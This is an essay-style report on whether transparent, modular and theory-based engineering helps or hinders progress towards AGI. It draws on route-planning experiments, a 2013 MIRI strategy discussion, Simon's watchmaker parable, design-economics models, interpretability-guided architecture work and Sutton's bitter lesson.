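# Does well-founded, compositional and transparent design help or hinder the path to AGI?

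## The four design qualities and the question about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Most current attempts to build one rely on deep learning. Engineers choose a neural network with many layers, and a training procedure adjusts its numerical weights, often billions of them, to reduce its error on data. Nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn input into output. The method has worked remarkably well, but engineers mostly cannot explain how the resulting systems work internally, although they can test them. Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence requires this opacity or is delayed by it.

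This report considers four qualities of engineering design. A design is well-founded if it rests on a theory that engineers can use to explain why the system succeeds and predict how it will behave in untested cases. It is compositional if the behaviour of the whole follows from the behaviour of the parts and their arrangement. It is modular if the parts have fixed interfaces, so an engineer can replace one without rebuilding the rest. It is transparent if a person can inspect the system and see why it does what it does. Good conventional software tends to have all four, which is probably why people so often argue about them as if they were one.

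### Two ways to build a route planner

A program that gives driving directions can have all of these qualities or almost none. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how to build both kinds. An engineer can map every street and intersection and run a search algorithm over the map. Or the engineer can collect turn-by-turn directions from many trips, train a network to predict the next turn, and hope that it learns the map in the process.

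For the search, the classic choice is A* ("A star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. Until then, they wrote, search had "no underlying theory", only various ad hoc strategies. A* keeps a list of the places it has reached but not yet explored beyond. For each place n it computes

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the length of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the distance still to go. The algorithm takes the place with the smallest total, adds that place's neighbours to the list, and repeats until the destination itself has the smallest total. A planner can use straight-line distance for h, since no road is shorter than that.

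*Correction to "A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths"* restates the original result that if h never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* finds a shortest path whenever any path exists. To see why, suppose A* were about to stop with a route of length C, when the shortest route has a smaller length C*. Then some place n on the shortest route must still be waiting on the list, already reached by a shortest path. Its total is the true distance to n plus an estimate no larger than the true remaining distance, so it is at most C* and therefore below C. But A* always takes the place with the smallest total, so it would have moved on to n instead of stopping.

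This planner is well-founded, because the theorem covers cities where nobody has tested it. It is compositional, because the guarantee for the whole planner follows from one property of h and the accuracy of the map. An engineer can swap Manhattan's map for Lisbon's without changing the search code. It is also transparent, because the search tree records which places the algorithm explored and with what totals, so anyone can see why it preferred one avenue to another.

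Vafa and colleagues built the other kind of planner. They trained transformers, the network design behind today's language models, on directions through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from 2.9 million shortest routes. On origin-destination pairs it had not seen, 97% of its routes were the shortest possible, which is impressive for a system that never received a map. The researchers then added detours. When they replaced 1% of the network's proposed turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. When they replaced 10% with the legal turn the network ranked lowest, the share fell to 6%. The A* planner can handle a detour with little extra computing by searching again from the driver's new location.

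The fragility varied a lot with the training data. A larger network trained on 91 million random walks through the city still produced valid routes 74% of the time when random turns replaced three quarters of its own. But when Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by this network's routes, the map had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other roads. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

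Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found in *World Modeling in Transformers* that the same random-walk network did contain a faithful map. From the network's internal activity, they could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited that activity to move the taxi's recorded position to a different intersection, the network's next turn was right for the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit. They traced the network's errors to how it stores the map. About 4,500 intersections share a small, overlapping set of internal directions, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger than it. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides that stayed on real streets from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network trained on shortest routes had a much poorer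 map, with only 12.7% of intersections identifiable with at least 90% accuracy.

So external tests had misled careful researchers about what the network contained, and only later work on its internals corrected the mistake. This is some evidence that an opaque system need not stay opaque, but it comes from one small world with a few thousand states and fixed rules, a limit that Beckmann and colleagues acknowledge.

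### Where the qualities come apart

The random-walk network is a stack of 48 blocks of identical design. It is highly modular in the sense that an engineer can add or widen blocks without inventing anything new. But no single block contains the map it has learned, or even one street such as Broadway. An engineer can close a street in the A* planner by deleting one entry. The network has no such entry, so the obvious remedy is to retrain it on routes from the changed city. Engineers do have some influence over what a network learns, but they exert it through data and objectives rather than by installing a part. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, for example, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) changed the training objective so that a transformer also had to predict its own next internal state, and they obtained a more consistent map and better handling of detours.

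Modular design can also lack compositional guarantees. Suppose an engineer replaces the planner's map of distances with a map of travel times, and sets h to the straight-line distance divided by a speed of 50 kilometres an hour. The parts still fit together and the program runs. But cars travel much faster than that on a motorway, so h now overestimates the time remaining there and the theorem no longer applies. A* may return a slower route without warning, because the interface between the parts checks only that h is a number, and the guarantee also requires that h never overestimates.

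Theory and readability can just as easily occur without each other. An A* search tree for a whole continent can have millions of entries, and the proof covers all of them, though nobody will ever read them. Anyone can understand a hand-written driving rule such as "avoid the bridge when the load exceeds ten tonnes", but no theory shows that a set of such rules produces good routes. A large enough set also stops being readable, because even though each line is still plain, with 100,000 of them a person can find out which will apply at once and which will override others only by running the system.

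### Muehlhauser's survey of 2013

That problem of scale was one of the open questions in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 survey by Luke Muehlhauser. He was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Muehlhauser found it hard to say what the field's consensus was, so he set out what he called one common view. On that view, testing a black box gives some confidence that it will behave as intended, but a system open to inspection allows further checks, up to mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. By then, engineers had used such proofs on flight control software, pacemakers and operating system kernels, among other things.

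The strongest methods seemed to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser quoted Nusser (2009), who found that methods with high predictive performance, such as neural networks, were usually hard to interpret, while interpretable ones, such as decision trees, rule systems and linear models, usually had limited performance. Of three families of methods, Muehlhauser considered machine learning, with neural networks as the main example, mostly opaque, though less so where it used decision trees or Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables joined by probabilities). Evolutionary algorithms, which breed candidate solutions by mutation and selection, tended to produce tangled solutions that people struggled to understand. Logical methods, which use hand-written statements with precise meanings, were the most transparent but were used much less.

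He acknowledged the limits of the logical methods. A proof's value depends on how well the specifier foresaw the conditions the system will meet. Proofs also take a lot of work, and in one much-cited industrial project engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

The survey's evidence for a tension between power and transparency consists of expert judgements and one graph that places a handful of methods along the two axes. Muehlhauser granted that the graph covered a tiny sample but held that the trend was broader. Even if he was right, a pattern across the methods of 2013 has at least two explanations. The hardest problems may have solutions too intricate for anyone to summarise, or researchers may have put their effort into performance and never got round to transparency.

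His own open questions also complicate the pattern. A logical system of 200 rules might be more transparent than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, he wrote, but the comparison is less clear at 100,000 of each, since a person can at least query the network for the probability it assigns to some claim. He doubted that a label like "logic-based" reliably predicts transparency, because engineers can express the same probabilistic model as a logical system or a Bayesian network. He also asked how much transparency belongs to a system and how much to the user interface through which people inspect it. Access to a system's internals is necessary for transparency but far from sufficient. Even a complete computer emulation of a human brain, stored and searchable, would be mostly a black box to us, at least until neuroscience caught up.

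### The meeting of October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Muehlhauser and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI, met three sceptics of MIRI's strategy: Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, a Stanford postdoctoral researcher in biophysics who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements alongside a partly paraphrased transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*. The five mainly discussed how to make advanced AI safe. Their comments on the path to AGI were made in passing and were opinions rather than findings, but they identified the points of disagreement unusually well.

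Muehlhauser thought the easiest and fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms" (a kluge is a clumsy assembly that happens to work). He contrasted this with autopilot software, whose makers choose a quite different architecture because they need guarantees about its behaviour.

Yudkowsky believed that throughout the history of AI, researchers have first looked for an effective algorithm and only afterwards tried to interpret it. They put more work into interpretation if it is easy, but give up and use the algorithm anyway if it is hard. He allowed that if transparency turned out to be easy enough, it would need no commercial push, because programmers find it easier to write things they understand.

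In Steinhardt's experience, the two kinds of work were "very interleaved" rather than sequential. People have to debug a system to get it working at all, and debugging takes some insight into what the system is doing. The need is greater for larger systems. Yudkowsky replied that the main pressure was still towards performance and that people pursued understanding as far as debugging required, and Steinhardt agreed. That left them differing only on how much understanding debugging requires, which may be rather little for a large trained network.

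They also disagreed about what counts as understanding. When Steinhardt pointed out that researchers usually have some theoretical justification for what they try, Yudkowsky answered that this is not the same as transparent internals. His example was the single decision tree, which a person can read, unlike the combinations of many trees that perform better. Steinhardt doubted that even a single tree is readable, since each branch may test a mixture of variables that means nothing to the reader. Yudkowsky had also said that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, played nothing like him. Amodei defended Deep Blue, replying that one can look at its search tree and summarise which replies it predicts and how it would respond to them.

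Amodei and Yudkowsky also came closer than one might expect on whether a well-understood system could contain an opaque part. Amodei asked whether a safe AI could include a statistical vision system that nobody could fully interpret. Yudkowsky was basically content with that, provided that people understood the learning algorithm and that the component only formed beliefs and made no decisions about policy. He worried about the overall architecture, and said that one can perhaps take pieces out of a kluge but probably cannot put a safe design on top of it.

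After the exchange on Deep Blue, Yudkowsky conceded that if safe AI proved much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency had proved easier. Amodei called this the "linchpin" of the whole debate. Karnofsky then asked separately how hard transparency will be and how interested people will be in it by default. On the first question, according to MIRI's summary, Steinhardt and Amodei thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of a question-answering AI, while Yudkowsky expected internals to be opaque at first and to become partially transparent only later. If the taxi network is any guide, the years since look more like Yudkowsky's account.

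### Speed, possibility and choice

Much of the argument since then has mixed up three questions: whether design with these four qualities would reach AGI sooner than design without them, whether a system can have them and be generally intelligent at all, and which path developers will take. A yes to the first implies a yes to the second, but such a system could be possible without being the fastest route. MIRI's position in 2013 was roughly that a rigorous design could reach AGI but a kluge would probably get there first.

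Separating these questions changes what some familiar claims can support. Steinhardt's opinion that logical approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI is about possibility, but it covers only one family of methods, and a system can be transparent without being a set of logical axioms. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods given more computation beat methods built on human understanding. On its face, this is a claim about speed, although people also cite it as if it settled the question of possibility.

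Which design laboratories choose depends on their incentives as much as on which design would reach AGI sooner. Suppose a system built from understood, replaceable parts would make more progress over twenty years, because each improvement builds on the last. A laboratory that needs a better system by next spring may still train an opaque network, and its rivals may do so for the same reason. Yudkowsky's forecast that people will use what works, whether or not they can interpret it, could therefore come true even if everyone, including him, agreed that the understood system was the quicker way to AGI.

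## The case that well-founded, modular design speeds progress

The belief that parts people understand and can replace speed progress is much older than deep learning. Its best-known illustration is a parable by Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) argued that complex things as different as cells and governments tend to consist of parts within parts because they can form much faster than complex things without this structure.

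### Building in stages

Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds units of ten parts that hold together on their own, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current unit.

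Suppose the phone rings with probability p each time a watchmaker adds a part, and let S(k) be the average number of placements he needs to complete a unit of k parts. He first has to get k − 1 parts together, which takes S(k − 1) placements on average, and then place one more. With probability p the phone rings during that last placement and he faces the whole job again. Hence

S(k) = S(k − 1) + 1 + p × S(k)

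and, starting from S(0) = 0,

S(k) = ((1 − p)^(−k) − 1) / p

Simon took p to be 0.01. Tempus, who assembles all 1,000 parts in one go, then needs about 2.3 million placements per watch. Hora builds 111 ten-part units (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself) at an average of 10.57 placements each, or about 1,170 in total, so he works nearly 2,000 times as fast.

Simon's estimate was about 4,000. The corrected figure comes from Saltzer (1996), *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT. One of the three ratios Simon multiplied compared the work each man loses per interruption, about 100 placements for Tempus and five for Hora. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten placements, so his attempts average 9.6 placements rather than five, which roughly halves his advantage.

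The result depends heavily on the interruption rate, and a factor of two hardly matters. If the phone rings once in 1,000 placements instead of once in 100, the formula gives about 1,720 placements per finished watch for Tempus and 1,116 for Hora. If it never rings, Tempus is faster, with 1,000 placements to Hora's 1,110. Simon told his readers not to take the number seriously, but he thought the direction of the effect was clear. That is true for large systems whose builders often have to start again.

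It is harder to say whether AI researchers are in that position. Simon extended the parable to problem solving, where recognisable partial progress plays the role of Hora's stable units. He imagined a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who guesses blindly should expect to try half of the 100^10 combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he needs only about 500 tries.

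Deep learning also gets frequent feedback, like the clicks that guide the thief. Each training step calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. Progress accumulates without anyone dividing up the problem beforehand. I think this seriously weakens the parable as an argument for modular design, because the thief succeeds through frequent feedback, and modules are only one way to get it. Still, the feedback inside a training run doesn't show which of the researchers' own choices was a mistake. If the finished model disappoints them, they may have to change something and train again from the beginning, much like Tempus.

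### When nobody knows the right division

Hora also knew where to divide the watch. Simon's theory covers nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact strongly within a unit and weakly between units. His example was a building with good insulation between the rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out, so after a few hours one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures. Simon wrote that "vanishingly few" of all conceivable systems have this property, but he believed that they are common in nature because they have time to evolve. He left open how far the world only looks hierarchical because people fail to notice the rest of it.

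Nobody knows whether intelligence is nearly decomposable, and the safe suggests why this matters. Suppose the dials work in pairs, and a click sounds only when both dials of a pair are right. A thief who knows the pairs needs about 25,000 tries. If he thinks the dials are independent and turns them one at a time, he will usually hear nothing. He could still find the pairs by testing all 45 possible ones, which takes at most 450,000 tries, far fewer than the fifty billion billion needed without clicks. But if the click came only when all ten dials were right, no way of dividing the problem would help him. Dividing a problem wrongly is therefore a recoverable mistake when only a few parts interact at a time, but not when they all do.

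Saltzer listed arguments against hierarchical design that Simon left out, including the difficulty of finding the right hierarchy "among thousands of competing, equally plausible, but wrong organizations". He also pointed out that Simon's thesis is about which complex systems survive, not whether designers should start with a hierarchy. Early file systems were flat lists, as were the names of computers on a network, and engineers added the hierarchy after seeing the systems in use. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, from the 2013 meeting, that AI researchers find something that works first and try to understand it afterwards.

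In a simulation of innovation in complex products, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, found that dividing a system too little slows improvement and can lock designers into an inferior product. Dividing it too much can be worse because, in the extreme case, the designs go round in circles and stop improving altogether. For example, if one team's module uses metres and another's uses feet, and each team switches to the unit the other used last month without consulting it, they will swap units every month and never agree, even though both are acting sensibly given what they know.

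A simulation cannot show how AI research behaves, but this one suggests that designers who are unsure where to draw module boundaries should prefer a few large modules to many small ones. The record of learned systems overtaking hand-designed ones suggests that researchers have often drawn those boundaries in the wrong places.

### Improving many parts at once

Simon was concerned with getting a system built at all, while Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School asked why modular systems keep improving afterwards. Their main historical case is IBM's System/360, a family of computers from the 1960s. Until then each new computer had to be designed from scratch, and supporting older programs was becoming a problem of "nightmarish proportions" (*Design Rules*, excerpted in the Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry*, 2000). IBM responded by fixing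 the interfaces between parts in advance. Baldwin calls such interfaces design rules, and she said on the podcast The Innovation Show that they are valuable because people who had no hand in the original design can build parts that fit it.

Baldwin and Clark treat each module as an option, in the financial sense of a right its holder need not use. A designer who develops a new disk drive can keep the old one if the new one is worse. Suppose a new processor adds three units of value to a computer and a new drive subtracts two. Customers who have to accept both gain one unit, while customers who can take the processor and keep the old drive gain three.

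Takizawa (2003), in *Coordination Costs and the Optimal Partition of a Product Design*, restates the idea as a formula. Let the value of a new design, compared with the current one, be a random number X from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average new designs are no better than old ones. But designers discard the bad ones, so they gain X when it is positive and nothing otherwise, and the average gain is

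σ / √(2π) ≈ 0.4σ

Now split the system into m equal modules whose values vary independently and add up to the value of the whole. Variances of independent quantities add, so each module has variance σ²/m and standard deviation σ/√m. Redesigning one module is worth 0.4σ/√m on average, and there are m of them, so the total is

m × 0.4σ/√m = 0.4σ√m

A system of 25 modules gains five times as much from a round of redesign as an indivisible one, for the same amount of new design. The gain grows only with the square root of the number of modules, because the more modules there are, the less redesigning each one can improve the system.

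Designers can do better still if several teams attempt the same module. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Design Economics*, Baldwin and Clark measure this benefit by the expected best result of the parallel attempts. With two attempts, and the old design to fall back on, the average gain rises from 0.4 to about 0.68 standard deviations. Two attempts at each of 25 modules also give over 33 million possible new machines, and designers can find the best one by choosing the better attempt for each module. I think this is the most persuasive part of the case, because it explains how thousands of people who never meet can improve one product.

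The formula omits costs, however. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) subtracts the cost of running experiments and of creating the modular architecture, and allows for a module's "visibility", roughly how many other modules have to change when it does. Takizawa adds the cost of coordination. When one design decision depends on another, the people responsible have to talk, and he assumes that this costs more between teams than within one. Splitting a system into more modules therefore makes coordination more expensive.

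In the worst case, every module depends on every other, so m modules have m(m − 1)/2 pairs to coordinate. If coordinating each pair reduces the gain by 0.01σ, the net gain is highest at eight modules. At 25 modules, the option value is 2σ but coordination subtracts 3σ, so the designers would be better off leaving the system whole. The best number is much larger when few modules depend on each other. We therefore can't conclude much about AI from the square-root law without knowing how much an AI system's parts depend on each other.

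Trained networks seem to be very tangled. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) uses a phrase that Sculley and colleagues coined in an earlier study of machine-learning software, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Because one training process adjusts every part of a network to reduce a single measure of error, each part comes to rely on the quirks of the others. Suppose a driving system's vision component tends to report cyclists as pedestrians, and its planning component has learned to leave extra room for fast-moving pedestrians. An engineer who installs a more accurate vision component may well make the car less safe. The values of the two improvements can't simply be added, as Takizawa's formula requires.

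Deep learning does benefit from parallel improvements to the methods for building and training networks. One group can publish a better training algorithm and another a better type of layer, and a third can use both in its next model. This is probably one reason the field has moved so fast. But the third group usually has to retrain its model to get the benefit, whereas the owner of a System/360 could plug in a new drive.

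### Reusing trained models

If the parts inside a network are hard to swap, engineers can build systems from whole networks instead. Du and Kaelbling (2024) argue for this in *Compositional Generative Modeling*, using generative models, which learn a probability distribution over things such as images or plans and then draw new examples from it. They combine models by multiplying their probabilities. A candidate scores highly only if every model assigns it a reasonable probability, so each model constrains the result.

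Their simplest case is planning. One model learns from recorded movements which paths through an environment are possible, and assigns each path τ a probability p(τ). A separate function r(τ, s, g) is high only for paths that begin at s and end at g. Sampling from

q(τ) ∝ p(τ) × r(τ, s, g)

gives possible paths from s to g, although nobody trained the movement model to reach a goal. Du and Kaelbling describe more ambitious combinations too. A language model proposes the steps of a task, a video model predicts what carrying them out would look like, and an action model works out the movements, and together they yield plans on which all three agree. Nobody has to train a single large model on that task.

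Dividing a distribution can also save a lot of data. Learning four variables A, B, C and D jointly, each with K possible values, takes on the order of K⁴ samples. If A and B are independent of everything else, we can learn p(A), p(B) and p(C, D) separately, and the largest of these needs only about K² samples. For K = 10, that is 100 samples instead of 10,000. In Du and Kaelbling's comparison of the two approaches on movement through a maze, the divided model simulated the movement more accurately from a small number of recorded runs and trained in fewer steps.

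However, as they acknowledge, the designer has to know the independence structure beforehand. Suppose switches A and B are always in the same position, which is up half of the time. Separate models of A and B will each learn that frequency perfectly, but the product of the two models will put the switches in different positions in half of its samples. More data will not fix this, whereas a single model of both switches would learn the link almost immediately.

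Du and Kaelbling reply, first, that a slightly wrong division can still beat a single model when data are limited, because there is less to learn. That seems right, though the advantage is temporary wherever data keep growing. Their second reply addresses the problem of unknown boundaries more directly: training can sometimes discover the components. In one experiment they describe, two models learned to separate objects in two collections of images without labels, and the researchers then combined objects from both collections in new scenes. Objects in a picture are a favourable case, since people can see at once whether the model has found the right ones. I don't know of a comparable way to check whether a model has found the right components of, say, legal reasoning. Researchers also dispute whether large networks can handle new combinations without such design, and tests of compositional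 generalization have given mixed results.

They also cite a result in which five copies of GPT-3.5 that exchanged answers scored 58.0% on a set of mathematics problems, while the larger GPT-4 alone scored 55.0%. The margins of error are nearly three points on each side, so it is unclear which did better. Five copies of one model are also very different from interchangeable specialists.

Trained modules have also been reused in more ordinary cases. Menik and Ramaswamy (2023), in *Towards Modular Machine Learning Solution Development*, wanted to classify land use in satellite images partly hidden by clouds. They had few labelled images, so besides a single end-to-end network they built two-stage systems, with one network to remove the clouds and another to classify the result. The cloud remover needs no land-use labels, and they later reused it to predict how the same land would look in near-infrared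 light. They judged modular solutions promising after testing them on three small problems. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, describe researchers who split a trained classifier into separate yes-or-no classifiers, one per category, and recombined these into new classifiers without retraining. Sun and Guyon also describe how modularity helps with debugging. If a manufacturing process has separate stages for buying material, forging parts and assembling them, engineers can correct a problem with bad material by changing only the buying stage.

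Schuler and colleagues propose a general way of joining learned parts through a symbolic seam, their term for a checkpoint on the connection between two components. Ordinary software at the seam checks that whatever passes through has the declared form, tests it against a numbered set of rules, and records its decision and the evidence for it. Because learned components make errors at random, the declared form can include statistical properties. For example, an engineer might require a component's confidence to be calibrated, so that its answers at 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

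Their example is a company assistant that answers questions, drafts support tickets and starts approval procedures. Suppose the company changes its rules on who may approve a purchase. If the rules exist only in a network's weights, someone has to retrain the network and test everything again. If the rules are in prompts, someone has to find and edit each one, with no systematic way to check the effect. With a seam, the company issues a new version of the rules, tests it at that one point, and goes back to the old version if something breaks. Engineers can also replace the network behind the seam if the replacement meets the same declared conditions.

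Schuler and colleagues offer this as an architecture with a research agenda, and present no measurements of it. They say that practical tools remain "an open challenge", and that a seam guarantees checks on the declared interface but not that the reasoning beyond it is complete. The travel-time version of the A* planner failed because of this same limit, though its undeclared condition fits in one line. For the output of a general reasoning system, writing down every condition that later components rely on could be nearly as hard as building the system.

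The proposal is also mostly about making it easier to change a system that already works. Companies may well want that, but it would bring AGI sooner only if the difficulty of making changes is what currently holds researchers back.

### Understanding inside deep learning

The evidence closest to AGI research concerns well-founded design more than modular design. Researchers have sometimes used an understanding of neural networks to build better ones, and three cases from deep learning differ greatly in how much theory they involved. In each case the improved network was opaque, which makes these cases harder to use as arguments against opacity.

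Theory helped most in setting the learning rate, the number that controls how far each training step moves the weights. A poor choice can ruin a training run, and laboratories cannot afford to try many values on their largest models. They would like to find the best value on a small network and reuse it on a large one, but with the usual settings the best value changes with size. Suppose a network's output is the sum of n units' activities, each multiplied by a weight. Adam, a common training method, moves every weight by roughly the same amount, in whichever direction reduces the error. These changes all push the output the same way, so doubling the network's width roughly doubles how far the output moves in one step. A learning rate that suits the small network therefore makes the large one overshoot.

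Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived how each layer's starting weights and learning rate must change with width so that every layer keeps learning at a comparable pace, even in the limit of infinite width. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested these rules in *Tensor Programs V* by tuning a network of 40 million parameters and using the same settings for one of 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as training the large model once. This is well-founded design because the researchers derived the rules first and used them to choose settings at sizes they had not tried. However, the derivation covers only width, and the evidence that the settings also carry over to deeper networks and longer training is experimental. The theory also did not make the trained network easier to interpret.

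Scaling laws owed much less to theory. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that the error fell along a smooth power-law curve as they added parameters, data or computation. Doubling the number of parameters, with ample data, cut the error by about 5%. A laboratory can train small models and extend such a curve to estimate the error of a much larger model before paying to train it. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also noted that some abilities remained hard to predict.

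Such prediction is remarkable for a method with so little explanation behind it, and it probably did more than any theorem to persuade companies to build large models. But curves can mislead when nobody knows why they hold. Kaplan's team concluded that a laboratory with more computation should use most of it on a larger model and little on more data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but learned from more than four times as much text. It used about the same computation and did better on most tests. They attributed part of the disagreement to learning-rate schedules that the earlier team had not matched to the length of training. Theoretical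 accounts of why scaling laws hold came later, so I would call this careful measurement, which well-founded design needs, but without the theory it also needs.

Interpretability research provided a test. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described components inside transformers that search the earlier text for the current word and copy whatever followed it last time. If a document mentions "Hora Tempus" and later "Hora" again, such a component makes the model more likely to predict "Tempus" next. Transformers do this through attention, which compares every word with every earlier one, so the computation required grows with the square of the text's length.

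Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) wanted to replace attention with something that needed less computation. They turned to state-space models, which come from control theory and carry a compressed summary of the text forward from word to word. These models worked worse than attention on language, and it was unclear why. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the team turned the interpretability finding into small artificial exercises in copying and recall, and found that existing state-space models did poorly on them. They then designed a layer called H3 to supply the missing abilities. One part remembers the previous word, another stores the pairs, and a multiplication step compares them with the current word. H3 solved the exercises almost perfectly and came close to transformers in predicting ordinary text. Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023) used similar exercises to design a successor, Hyena, and reported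 that it matched transformer quality with 20% less training computation.

Here engineers learned what one network lacked by understanding the insides of another, which is how advocates of transparency hope research will proceed. But the exercises were too easy. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 models and found that Hyena-type designs still lagged behind attention on ordinary text. They traced 82% of the gap to recall, the ability the exercises were supposed to test. The earlier exercises had required recalling one item at a time, while real text requires recalling many, at unpredictable places. Using a harder exercise, they designed a hybrid that closed nearly all of the gap, partly by putting some attention back.

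## The case that general intelligence requires giving these qualities up

Hyena's designers ran into trouble because recall is harder in real text than in their exercises. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), believes that AI researchers have underestimated the world's complexity in this way for seventy years. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that researchers like to build their own knowledge of a problem into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and the eventual breakthrough comes from a general method that can use far more computation. A researcher with a fixed amount of computation can do little except add knowledge. But computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it soon becomes available, and the added knowledge tends to complicate the system in ways that make the extra computation harder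 to use.

### Four defeats for built-in knowledge

In 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching on a massive scale, to the dismay of most computer-chess researchers, who had tried to exploit what people understand about the game. Something similar happened about twenty years later in Go, where researchers had put great effort into avoiding search. The successful programs combined large-scale search with a judgement of which positions are good, which they learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, an American defence research agency, some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. They lost to entrants using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. Deep learning later did better with even less built-in knowledge.

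Sutton gave no error rates, but the change in his fourth case, computer vision, is well documented. Around 2010 the strongest image classifiers worked in stages. Software cut a picture into overlapping patches and described each with a SIFT descriptor, 128 numbers that record how brightness changes in different directions. Another stage condensed all the descriptors into one long list of numbers, a Fisher vector, by comparing them with those of typical patches. Only the last stage, a simple classifier, learned from labelled pictures. Each stage had a clear job, and an engineer could replace any of them.

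Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a single network with 60 million weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs to classify images from their pixels into 1,000 categories. The usual test counts an answer as wrong if the right category is not among a system's five best guesses. On the 2010 test pictures, the network was wrong 17.0% of the time and the best published pipeline 25.7%. In the 2012 competition, the team's combination of several networks had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. The network's first layer had learned to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour, including some features that earlier researchers had designed by hand.

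### What a restriction costs

A short mathematical argument explains why hand-designed systems might stall. Let W be the set of all systems that a training procedure could produce, and R the smaller set that also meet some requirement, such as being readable or having certain modules. Let E(s) be the error of system s. Every member of R also belongs to W, so

min E(s) over W ≤ min E(s) over R

The best system in the wider set is therefore at least as good as the best in the restricted one.

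With little data, however, the restriction can help. Suppose a drive across town takes 30 minutes on average on dry days and 34 on wet days, with a standard deviation of 8 minutes around each average. One researcher believes that rain makes no difference, and predicts the average of all recorded drives. Another averages the dry and wet days separately. If each has n records of each kind, the expected squared errors in their estimates of the averages are

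one average: 4 + 32/n

separate averages: 64/n

The 4 is the square of two minutes, the amount by which even a perfect overall average of 32 is wrong on both kinds of day. The other terms come from chance variation in the records, and the first researcher's is half as large because she uses all the records at once. With two records of each kind, her error is 20 and the second researcher's is 32, so the wrong theory predicts better. With eight of each kind, the errors are equal. With 100, hers is 4.32 and the second researcher's is 0.64, and hers can never fall below 4, however many drives she records. This is a small example of the pattern Sutton describes, with data in place of computation.

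But the two sides of the inequality can also be equal. If rain made no difference, the restricted researcher's error would be 32/n and the other's 64/n, so the restricted researcher would do better with any amount of data. The A* planner is extremely restricted, yet no system can find a shorter route when the map is accurate. A restriction worsens results in the long run only if it excludes the best system. Nobody knows whether readability or modularity excludes the best general reasoners, though researchers have measured how much performance interpretable models lose on narrower tasks.

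### Interfaces and compounding errors

A fixed interface limits the information one part of a system can pass to another. Suppose a traveller asks an airport assistant for directions to her gate, and the audio is unclear about whether she said fifteen or fifty. The speech module, which starts by treating the two as equally likely, gives "fifteen" a probability of 60%. The route module has data showing that she is flying to Lisbon, and that nine in ten Lisbon flights leave from gate 50 and the rest from gate 15. If it receives both probabilities, it can compare 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for gate 15 with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for gate 50, which makes gate 50 six times as likely.

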